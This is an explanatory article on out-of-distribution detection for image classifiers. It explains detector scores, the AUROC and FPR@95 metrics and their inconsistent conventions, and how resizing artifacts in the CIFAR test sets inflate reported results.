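# How benchmark construction inflates reported progress in detecting novel inputs

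## What it means to detect a novel input, and how detectors are tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained classifier belongs to none of the classes in its training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The system should reject a selfie or pass it to a person rather than label it as a dish. Inputs from the training classes are called in-distribution (ID), or known, and inputs from any other class are called OOD, or novel. Researchers measure progress on a handful of public image collections, and the scores depend largely on what those collections contain.

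### Why a classifier gives a confident wrong answer

An ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It computes a score for each label and returns the one with the highest score, with no option for "none of these". It therefore gives one of the listed labels even to an object that fits none of them. Sun and Dong (2023) call this inevitable in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*.

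The wrong label often comes with high confidence. Most classifiers end in the softmax function, which uses exponentials to turn the raw numbers into positive probabilities that add up to one. The exponentials turn a modest lead in the raw numbers into a very large lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

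Training also contributes, because a network only has to learn what separates the known classes from one another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a cat-and-dog classifier that is given a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog, although it looks like neither.

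Research on OOD detection began with Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper. They observed that the top probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own but is still useful for comparing inputs, since novel inputs tend to get lower values than known ones. The noise images averaged 91%, but a random real digit scored higher than a random noise image about 90% of the time. They proposed this top probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a baseline detector, and set up tasks in vision, text and speech on which others could try to beat it.

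### Which inputs count as novel

Test inputs can differ from training inputs in two ways. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, illustrate both with a vehicle's camera system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift because the system has no label for it. A car at night is a covariate shift because the image looks different but "car" is still the correct label. Yang and colleagues write X for images and Y for labels. In their notation, covariate shift changes the distribution P(X) but not the set of labels, while semantic shift changes both P(Y) and P(X).

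Mainstream OOD detection counts only semantic shift as novelty. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry dog is still a dog, and a good system should still classify it as one. In medical imaging, however, developers may want the model to refuse any input unlike its training data, whatever the label. The earliest tests also used a looser definition of novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted product reviews as novel for a classifier of film reviews, although the labels "positive" and "negative" apply equally to both.

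Novel inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training classes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears. A meerkat is near-OOD for this classifier because it is another animal in a similar kind of picture, while a photographed house number is far-OOD. The boundary between near and far has no agreed definition. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, bases it on whether the image style changes along with the class, while its successor sorts some test sets by how poorly detectors score on them.

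A neighbouring field, open-set recognition, asks a system to classify known inputs correctly and to reject inputs from unknown classes. Its tests usually split a single dataset. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes training a classifier on K of N classes and testing it on all N. With handwritten digits, for example, a researcher might train on six digits and treat the other four as unknown. OOD detection tests instead take their novel images from a different dataset. Yang and colleagues regard the two fields as working on the same problem under different benchmark traditions, and a later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), also names the benchmark set-up as the main difference. The set-up affects what a score means, because a second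 dataset usually differs from the first in resolution, framing and source, and a detector can use those differences. Held-out classes from one dataset tend to share all three, so the detector has little besides the class to go on.

Detecting new classes is also a different task from detecting the classifier's own mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the two as related problems and tested them separately. Jaeger and colleagues object that many later papers state error detection as their main purpose but test only the detection of new classes. Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier calls a bear an ape. Because the bear is a known input, the standard OOD test counts a detector as correct for accepting it, even though the classifier mislabeled it. Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors from several fields by measuring how many errors remained among the inputs each detector accepted. The plain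 softmax baseline performed best overall.

### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors work on an already trained classifier and draw on three stages of its computation. The network first turns the image x into a list of numbers z, its features. A final layer then turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits f₁ to f_K, where f_k = w_k·z + b_k and the weights w_k and b_k come from training. Finally, softmax converts the logits into the probabilities p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

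A detector reduces some of this to a single score S(x) and flags the input as novel when S(x) is below a threshold τ. Some papers reverse the sign so that a high score means the input is novel, but in the formulas below, a high score always means the input is known.

| Detector | Score S(x) | Stage it uses |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | max over k of p_k | probabilities |
| Maximum logit | max over k of f_k | logits |
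| Energy | log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)) | logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | −min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_k) | features |

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit score in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* to address a problem with large label sets. They pointed out that a classifier with a thousand classes, many of them similar, spreads its probability over several labels even for a familiar object. This lowers the MSP, so the detector wrongly flags a known image as novel. They therefore skipped the softmax and used the largest logit as the score.

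Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which is in effect a smoothed maximum over all the logits. (Energy itself is the negative of this score, and their general formula has a temperature, here set to 1.) They also showed how the three scores relate:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

If every logit rises by the same amount, the MSP does not change, but the maximum logit and energy scores increase. MSP therefore measures only how far the top class leads the rest, while the other two also depend on how high the logits are overall. Liu and colleagues compare two real images, one from the training classes and one of a house number. The MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

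In a made-up example with three classes (husky, wolf and truck), the scores disagree outright. The known input is a husky that looks a lot like a wolf. The novel input is a refrigerator, whose boxy shape looks a little like a truck and hardly at all like a dog.

| | Husky (known) | Refrigerator (novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for husky, wolf, truck | 10, 9.5, 1 | 0, 1, 5 |
| Probabilities | 0.622, 0.378, 0.000 | 0.007, 0.018, 0.976 |
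| MSP | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 5 |
| Energy score | 10.47 | 5.02 |

With any threshold between 0.62 and 0.98, the MSP detector flags the husky and accepts the refrigerator. A maximum-logit detector with a threshold between 5 and 10 correctly accepts the husky and flags the refrigerator. This difference depends entirely on the numbers chosen for the example. If the network had given the refrigerator a truck logit of 12, both detectors would have ranked it above the husky. In practice, the advantage of logit scores comes from an empirical tendency, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) again reports, for known inputs usually to get higher maximum logits than novel ones.

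The Mahalanobis score is computed from the features, without the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) averages the training features of each class to get a centre μ_k, and estimates one covariance matrix C for the scatter around all the centres. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest centre, with each direction scaled by how much known inputs vary along it. Nearest-neighbour scores don't use centres. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every feature vector to length one and takes the distance to the k-th closest training image. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines features and logits. It measures the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data, rescales it, and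 subtracts it from the energy score.

None of these quantities measures novelty itself. Li and colleagues argue that scores built on logits measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and that scores built on features measure distance from the training features. Either score can be a poor guide to whether an input is novel, which is what a user cares about. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its features, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes only slightly better than chance (53.7% against 50%).

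### The standard test

The usual test has changed little since 2016. A researcher trains a classifier on one dataset, treats another dataset as novel, scores the test images of both, and reports how well the scores separate the two groups. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, and took their novel images from SUN, a collection of scenes. Other common choices for CIFAR-10 are SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (more scenes). The label sets must not overlap, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, that overlapped with CIFAR classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this test, with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, and handwritten digits, house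 numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD.

Two numbers usually summarise the result. One is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a random known input x and a random novel input u,

AUROC = P(S(x) > S(u)), with ties counting one half.

Given n known and m novel test images, AUROC is the share of the n × m known-novel pairs in which the known image scores higher. Perfect separation gives 100% and chance gives 50%. For the husky and the refrigerator alone, AUROC is 0% under MSP and 100% under maximum logit. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC, along with the area under the precision-recall curve, because it needs no threshold.

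The other number, FPR@95, fixes a threshold first. Let τ be the value at which the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, so that P(S(x) ≥ τ) = 0.95. Then

FPR@95 = P(S(u) ≥ τ),

the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as known at that setting. Lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, already used it for its headline result, a fall from 34.7% to 4.3%. Some papers report the complement, the share of novel inputs caught.

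The definition of FPR@95 depends on which group counts as "positive". Liu and colleagues use known inputs, as above. Zhang and colleagues use novel ones, so their FPR@95 is the share of known inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it generally changes FPR@95, so FPR@95 figures from papers with different conventions are not comparable.

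### Choices that move the score

A benchmark builder settles several matters before any detector runs, and each can shift the result without any detector getting better at its job.

The choice of which images represent novelty matters most. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that MSP and maximum logit performed almost equally, with average AUROCs of 90.08% and 90.22%. With a scene classifier trained on Places365, the averages were 76.0% and 85.8%, but the gain came mostly from particular test sets. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs and from 65% to 79% on textures, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of scene types missing from the training data, arguably the case closest to actual use. Wang, Li and colleagues raise a related concern that a method can "hack" a test set with a single theme. Across nine detectors on one network, the best beat the average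 by 10.5 points on Textures and by 5.6 on OpenImage-O, a more varied set that they selected image by image.

How the test images are processed also affects a detector's measured performance. Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on two versions of the scene collection LSUN, one cropped and one resized. The FPR@95 of MSP was 30.8% on the cropped images and 52.2% on the resized ones, while that of the energy score was 8.3% and 27.6%. Switching between versions of LSUN changed the FPR@95 about as much as switching between detectors.

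Then there is the classifier underneath. Wang, Vaze and Han trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images. Classification accuracy barely moved (95.5% without it, 95.8% with it). Average AUROC over six novel datasets, however, fell for all three of the simplest scores, and their order reversed:

| Score | Ordinary training | With Mixup |
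|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| Maximum logit | 94.4% | 86.6% |
| Energy | 94.5% | 83.5% |

A paper that compared detectors on only one of these networks would have picked a different winner from a paper that used the other.

Some methods also train on extra images that stand in for novelty, a technique called outlier exposure. In the same study, it raised the average AUROC of MSP on the CIFAR-10 tests to 98.6%. On larger benchmarks, with maximum logit as the score, it did worse than ordinary training, at 78.9% against 82.7% overall when the extra images came from Places. Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the earlier success largely to the extra images resembling the test images. Open-set recognition discourages extra training data, so its results may differ from those of OOD detection for this reason alone.

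Tuning can leak information in a similar way. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and Zhang and colleagues list several well-known papers, including Lee and colleagues', that chose these settings using test images, both known and novel. In deployment, nobody has the novel inputs in advance. The settings can matter a great deal. With CIFAR-10 as known and SVHN as novel, the bare Mahalanobis score caught 54.5% of novel images at the 95% threshold, while the full version, which alters the inputs and takes a weighted sum over several layers, caught 96.4%. However, Lee and colleagues reported that performance stayed high when they tuned on training data alone. Zhang and colleagues now set aside validation images whose novel classes do not appear in the test.

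The last choice is the threshold. FPR@95 measures a detector at one threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them, so the two can rank detectors differently. On Textures, Liu and colleagues' energy score improved FPR@95 from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

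## The false positive rate at 95% recall, worked through

FPR@95 measures how often a detector produces false positives with a threshold in place, as it would have in actual use. Recall, or true positive rate, is the share of positives that a test detects.

### Two metrics with one name

Papers differ on which inputs count as positives, so FPR@95 can mean either the share of novel inputs accepted as known (when known inputs are the positives) or the share of known inputs flagged as novel (when novel inputs are the positives).

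In a made-up example, two detectors each score 100 known and 100 novel images on a scale from 1 to 4, where a high score means the image is judged to be known. The table shows the number of images at each score.

| Score | A: known | A: novel | B: known | B: novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 5 | 60 | 2 |
| 3 | 35 | 5 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 1 | 2 | 60 | 5 | 60 |

To accept 95 known images, detector A must accept scores of 3 and 4, which means also accepting 10 novel images. To flag 95 novel images, it must flag everything below 4, including 40 known images. Its FPR@95 is therefore 10% when known inputs are the positives and 40% when novel inputs are. For detector B, the figures are 40% and 10%. Both detectors have an AUROC of 93.7%, so which one looks better on FPR@95 depends only on which class is treated as positive.

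The two versions of the metric are sensitive to different weaknesses in a detector. When known inputs are the positives, known images with unusually low scores pull the threshold down and raise the false positive rate. When novel inputs are the positives, the rate rises because of novel images with unusually high scores.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows the same reversal with simulated scores. Two of the simulated detectors had an AUROC of 84.68%. At the threshold that caught 95% of novel inputs, the first wrongly flagged 60.8% of known inputs and the second 46.3%. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known inputs, the first missed 46.5% of novel inputs and the second 80.1%.

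### Which version papers and code use

The benchmark suite OpenOOD appears to have changed which inputs it treats as positives. The 2022 paper *OpenOOD* treats known inputs as positives for AUROC and the precision-recall curve, which implies the same for FPR@95. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues chose novel inputs instead, citing Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper among those that treat known inputs as positives.

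ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, serves as the known data in most large-scale tests. Two test sets for it, NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, treat known inputs as the positive class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test set of the same name, which consists of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), which covers medical images, names novel inputs as the positive class but defines FPR@95 at the point where 95% of the known data "is correctly classified".

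Software libraries also differ in which inputs they label as positives. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* uses novel inputs, although its documentation for FPR@95 refers to the ODIN paper, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues classify as using known inputs. The `detectors` library also uses known inputs.

All this makes it easy to mix the two metrics in one table, for instance by copying baselines from one paper and computing new results with another group's code. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues say that *OpenOOD* and the ViM paper use different metrics under the name FPR@95, and that some papers never state which they use. They do not identify a results table that combines the two, so it is unclear how often this happens. Mixing them could favor either the baselines or the new results, since neither metric is always lower. From here on, FPR@95 means the share of novel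 inputs accepted, unless otherwise noted.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a deployed classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 (1%) are novel and 9,900 are known. The threshold flags 5% of the known inputs, or 495, regardless of which detector is used. The only effect of a better detector is to flag more of the 100 novel inputs.

| FPR@95 | Novel inputs caught | Known inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
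|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | 495 | 6.6% |
| 17% | 83 | 495 | 14.4% |
| 0% | 100 | 495 | 16.8% |

The first two rows are close to real results. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a large pretrained classifier, with a version of the Mahalanobis score that first rescales the features to length one. The combination's FPR@95 was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 16.9% on NINCO.

Lowering FPR@95 from 65% to 17% cuts the number of missed novel inputs from 65 to 17, which is a large gain for anyone worried about misses. It changes much less for the person who checks the alarms, because about five alarms in six would be false even at an FPR@95 of 0%.

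In general, if π is the share of inputs that are novel and F is the FPR@95, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

precision = π(1 − F) / (π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π)).

At 95% recall and a false positive rate of 4.8%, precision reaches one half only when novel inputs make up at least about 4.8% of the stream. FPR@95 doesn't account for the share of novel inputs, so it makes detectors look better than they are where novel inputs are rare. It also doesn't measure how many novel inputs a detector would catch if an operator let it flag only 1% of known inputs.

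Under the other convention, 17% would be the share of *known* inputs flagged when the detector catches 95 of the 100 novel ones. The operator would then face 1,683 false alarms, and only 5.3% of alarms would be real. Someone who reads the figure under the wrong convention would misestimate the number of false alarms by more than a factor of three.

Precision-recall curves account for the mix of known and novel inputs, but only the mix in the test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues pair the same 48,365 known images with each novel set. At the 95% threshold, EVA02-L flags about 2,418 of these known images as novel. It also catches about 229 novel images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, for a precision of 8.7%, and about 4,886 in NINCO, for a precision of 66.9%. If NINCO had only 655 images and the same FPR@95, its precision would be 18%. Most of the difference in precision comes from how many novel images each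 team collected.

### When known inputs drift

The figure of 495 false alarms holds only if the threshold still accepts 95% of known inputs. A new camera or a change of season can lower the scores of known inputs without making them novel. If the old threshold now accepts only 85% of them, false alarms rise from 495 to 1,485. If the detector still catches 83 novel inputs, its precision falls from 14.4% to 5.3%.

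A benchmark sets its threshold on the known images in the test, so the same damage shows up as missed novel images instead of the false alarms an operator sees. Suppose drift moves ten known images from a score of 3 to a score of 2 for detector A in the first table. With the old threshold, the detector still accepts 10% of novel images but now flags 15% of known ones. A benchmark that recomputed the threshold would have to accept scores of 2 as well, and the FPR@95 would rise from 10% to 40%. The recomputed figure correctly indicates a worse detector, but it describes a threshold that nobody has deployed.

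An ordinary test contains no drift of this kind, so its FPR@95 is too optimistic for a system that will encounter such drift in use. Zhang and colleagues include a harder setting, full-spectrum detection, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the known test images. They report that this setting is a significant challenge for all current detectors. Gutbrod and colleagues argue, however, that in medicine, where a model may not generalise to a new scanner, flagging the drifted image can be more useful than accepting it.

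### Sampling error

FPR@95 is a proportion, so its sampling error follows from a short calculation, which Rozumnyi and colleagues give. Fix the detector and the threshold. For each of n novel images, let Zᵢ be 1 if the detector accepts the image and 0 if not. If the true acceptance rate is p, then the measured FPR@95 is the average of the Zᵢ, and

expected value = p,

variance = p(1 − p)/n.

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is at most 1/(2√n). A small test set makes the measured rate noisier but does not bias it. For the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, the bound is 1.95 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends less than 3.9 points either way.

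Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of fourteen other novel sets. Across eight classifiers, the subset average was always within 0.13 points of the full-set figure. With EVA02-L, the standard deviation between subsets was at most 1.8 points, so the 16.8-point gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and the next hardest set is far too large to be sampling noise.

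With EVA02-L on Fi-ImageNet-1k, eleven of the 21 detectors have an FPR@95 between 65.0% and 67.9%. All of them were tested on the same images, so they share part of their sampling error, and a small gap between two detectors might be real. Researchers would need to test the difference directly before ranking them.

The calculation also assumes that images are independent draws. This is reasonable for Fi-ImageNet-1k, where 655 images cover 522 classes, but less so for NINCO, where 5,879 images cover only 64. The formula gives NINCO a standard error of at most 0.65 points, which is correct for new images of the same 64 classes. For estimating performance on *other* novel classes, the sample size is effectively 64. If FPR@95 varied across classes with a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumed figure), the standard error of the class average would be 25/√64, or about 3.1 points.

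### Pooling images or averaging classes

NINCO also has two overall FPR@95 figures, because the results can be averaged in two ways. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute FPR@95 for each of the 64 classes and take the mean, so every class counts equally, however many images it has. Rozumnyi and colleagues average over images, which gives larger classes more weight. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco* contains a note that metrics over the entire dataset are "slightly different" from the original paper's for this reason.

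The difference can be larger on other data. If a test set has 300 images of one class, of which the detector accepts 10%, and 20 images of another, of which it accepts 90%, pooling the images gives a false positive rate of (30 + 18)/320, or 15%. Averaging the two classes' rates gives 50%.

Neither pooling nor averaging is correct in general. Pooling assumes that the system will meet novel classes in the same proportions as in the test set, while averaging assumes that every class is equally likely. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that anyone can model the true distribution of novel inputs, and recommend publishing the result for each class alongside the mean, because results can vary widely between classes. Their best detector on average, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it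 classified as bagels.

For simple synthetic images such as plain black or white frames, which a camera fault can produce, the paper proposes reporting the number of failed tests instead of an average. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Counting failures keeps a single bad result visible when an average over many easy cases would hide it.

### Where AUROC disagrees

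AUROC and FPR@95 can give opposite answers about which test is harder. Rozumnyi and colleagues compare Fi-ImageNet-1k with IN1k-OOD, a set of 50,000 photographs from classes that are nominally outside ImageNet-1K, some of which contain known objects after all. These are the best results with EVA02-L:

| Test set | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| IN1k-OOD | 83.3% | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 65.0% |

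Fi-ImageNet-1k is slightly easier than the other set by AUROC, but its FPR@95 is 16.8 points higher. However, Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors separately for each figure, and the four numbers come from four different detectors, so the table cannot show how one detector behaves on both sets.

Their full results contain a cleaner case, with one classifier (EVA02-L) and one set of images (Fi-ImageNet-1k). The energy score had an FPR@95 of 67.2% and an AUROC of 68.9%. KL-Matching, which compares an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, had an FPR@95 of 75.4% and an AUROC of 80.1%. The energy score was therefore 8.2 points better on FPR@95, where lower is better, but 11.2 points worse on AUROC.

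Both numbers come from the same curve. Write FPR@t for the share of novel inputs accepted when the threshold accepts a share t of known ones. Then

AUROC = 1 − (the average of FPR@t over all t from 0% to 100%).

FPR@95 is a single value in that average. The average is 31.1% for the energy score and 19.9% for KL-Matching, so KL-Matching must let in fewer novel images over much of the recall range, even though it lets in more at 95% recall.

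FPR@95 only loosely constrains AUROC. FPR@t never falls as t rises, so if F is the value at 95%, AUROC must lie between 0.95(1 − F) and 1 − 0.05F. For an FPR@95 of 65%, that allows any AUROC from about 33% to 97%. AUROC is an average, and much of it comes from thresholds that few people would use, such as one that rejects half of all known inputs. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the threshold that matters. An unlucky choice of threshold can also make a detector look worse than it would at a neighbouring one.

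### The case for FPR@95, and some alternatives

FPR@95 is more practical when known inputs are the positives, because an engineer can set the threshold from known data alone and keep it for every kind of novelty. If novel inputs are the positives, the threshold depends on novel images that nobody has in advance, and it changes from one test set to the next.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to thresholds fitted to each test set, because a deployed system has only one. They showed what is at stake with ODIN trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN) as novel inputs. They tried three thresholds:

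| How they set the threshold | Known inputs flagged | Novel inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates on SVHN itself | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 95% of known inputs accepted | 5.0% | 50.9% |
| Equal error rates on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 17.0% |

The AUROC was 89.9% throughout. The first threshold is unrealistic because it uses the test images. An engineer could use either of the other two, but would have to decide whether catching another third of the novel inputs is worth nearly four times as many false alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting both error rates at a single threshold for all novel sets.

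They also propose a new metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It needs novelty scores between 0 and 1, where high means novel. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, one curve tracks the share of known inputs flagged and another the share of novel inputs missed. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, and lower is better. The first area equals the mean score of the known inputs, and the second equals one minus the mean score of the novel inputs, so

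AUTC = (1 + mean known score − mean novel score)/2.

AUTC rewards a wide gap between the scores of known and novel inputs. Two of the imaginary detectors separated the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, but their AUTCs were 5.2% and 42.7%. The second detector's scores for the two groups were close together, so a small error in placing the threshold would have misclassified many inputs.

The formula also shows AUTC's main weakness, which is that stretching the scores changes their means, and hence the AUTC, even if the ranking stays the same and an adjusted threshold would give identical decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that AUTC weighs both kinds of error equally and that pushing scores towards 0 and 1 may conflict with making them calibrated probabilities. Energy and Mahalanobis scores also have no natural 0-to-1 scale. pytorch-ood now includes AUTC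 and rescales all scores by the lowest and highest in the test, so one extreme image can change every other image's score. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues still reported only AUROC and FPR@95.

Another alternative, used in open-set recognition, is the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. Unlike FPR@95 and AUROC, it counts a known input as correct only if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly. The curve plots the share of known inputs that meet both conditions against the share of novel inputs accepted, at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random known input is labeled correctly and scores above a random novel one.

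Suppose one system classifies 80% of known inputs correctly and has an AUROC of 90%, while another classifies 95% correctly and has an AUROC of 88%. The area under the OSCR curve lies between 70% and 80% for the first and between 83% and 88% for the second. The second system therefore ranks higher by OSCR despite its lower AUROC. OSCR is closer to the goal for a user who needs correct labels as well as rejections, but better classification can raise the area under its curve without any improvement in detecting novel inputs.

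## Resized photographs as novel inputs for CIFAR classifiers

CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than most photographs, so researchers shrink larger images to that size to test a CIFAR classifier on other scenes or objects. The shrunken sets that many papers have used since 2017 contain noise that CIFAR images lack. A detector can score well on these sets by responding to the noise, so the scores mostly overstate how well detectors recognise new classes.

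### The test suite of 2017

In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant assembled these sets to test their detector, ODIN. They took 10,000 test images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object classes, and 10,000 from LSUN, which has ten kinds of scene. From each collection they made two sets, one by cutting a random 32-by-32 patch out of every image and one by shrinking the whole image. They also shrank 8,925 scene photographs from iSUN and added two sets of random noise.

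ODIN modifies MSP by dividing the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before applying the softmax. It also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to rise more for known images than for novel ones. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each novel set, using 1,000 of its images. With a DenseNet (a common type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the FPR@95 on resized LSUN from MSP's 33.6% to 3.8%.

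Other groups soon adopted the sets. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) used all of them and added a test that pooled the sets of real images, so a single threshold had to work for every set. Sastry and Oore used the released Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN files in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019).

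Scores reached the ceiling within about two years. Lee and colleagues compared three detectors on the same CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet:

| Detector | Year | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC, LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2016 | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| ODIN | 2017 | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Mahalanobis (full version) | 2018 | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The Mahalanobis detector still reached AUROCs of 99.0% and 99.5% when Lee and colleagues tuned it on artificially perturbed training images instead of novel images, so tuning on novel images does not explain the results in the last row. The choice of tuning images mattered more with CIFAR-100 as the known data, where the same change lowered the AUROC from 98.2% on both sets to 87.9% and 82.3%.

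Early results suggested that the detectors were using something other than the class. Lee and colleagues noticed that features from the network's early layers, which mostly respond to edges, colours and fine texture, often separated Tiny ImageNet and LSUN from CIFAR-10 better than the final features did.

Ahmed and Courville (2019) pointed out in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that Tiny ImageNet also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. If we assume that a tenth of its images show such classes, roughly in line with the 1,203 images that Zhang and colleagues later removed, a detector that responded only to class could not tell those images from known ones. Its AUROC could be at most 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. A score of 99.5% means that the detector was also flagging pictures of dogs and cats, presumably because of how the images looked.

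### How shrinking an image adds noise

Shrinking a 256-by-256 photograph to 32 by 32 means replacing each block of 64 pixels with one. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. Better methods take a weighted average of the pixels in and around the block.

The difference shows up wherever the photograph has fine detail, such as grass or gravel. In a made-up example, a strip of gravel has 16 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 10, and the software shrinks it to four:

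| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 2, 8, 4, 6 | 7, 3, 9, 1 | 1, 9, 6, 4 | 8, 2, 3, 7 |
| Keep the first pixel | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Average the block | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When a photograph of gravel is shrunk, averaging each group of neighbouring pixels produces an even grey, which is how gravel looks from a distance. Keeping only one pixel from each group produces sharp jumps that correspond to nothing in the scene, an effect called aliasing, which covers the small image in speckle.

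If the novel images have this speckle and the known ones don't, a detector can tell them apart by measuring only roughness. It would flag a speckled picture of a cat as well as one of a church, but it wouldn't flag a properly shrunk picture of a church.

### A detector that only measures smoothness

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *CSI*, which mainly proposes a detector of the same name. The detector trains a network to distinguish images from rotated copies of themselves. In an appendix, they report that the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files contain artificial noise from "broken image operations", and a footnote links to a Twitter post about the same problem.

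They built a score that uses no neural network and no labels. It starts from an image's total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j.

In the gravel example, the total variation is 25 + 36 + 49 = 110 for the crude version and 0 for the averaged one. The smoothness score is the distance from the average total variation of the M training images x₁ to x_M:

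s(x) = |TV(x) − (1/M) Σ TV(x_m)|.

A high score here means the image is novel. Tack and colleagues also used a standard resizing function to make corrected test sets from 10,000 LSUN images and 10,000 ImageNet images. The table compares the AUROC of the smoothness score with that of two trained networks, an ordinary classifier with MSP and the best version of CSI.

| Novel set for CIFAR-10 | Smoothness | MSP | CSI |
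|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original files | 95.7% | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, original files | 90.5% | 88.3% | 97.6% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
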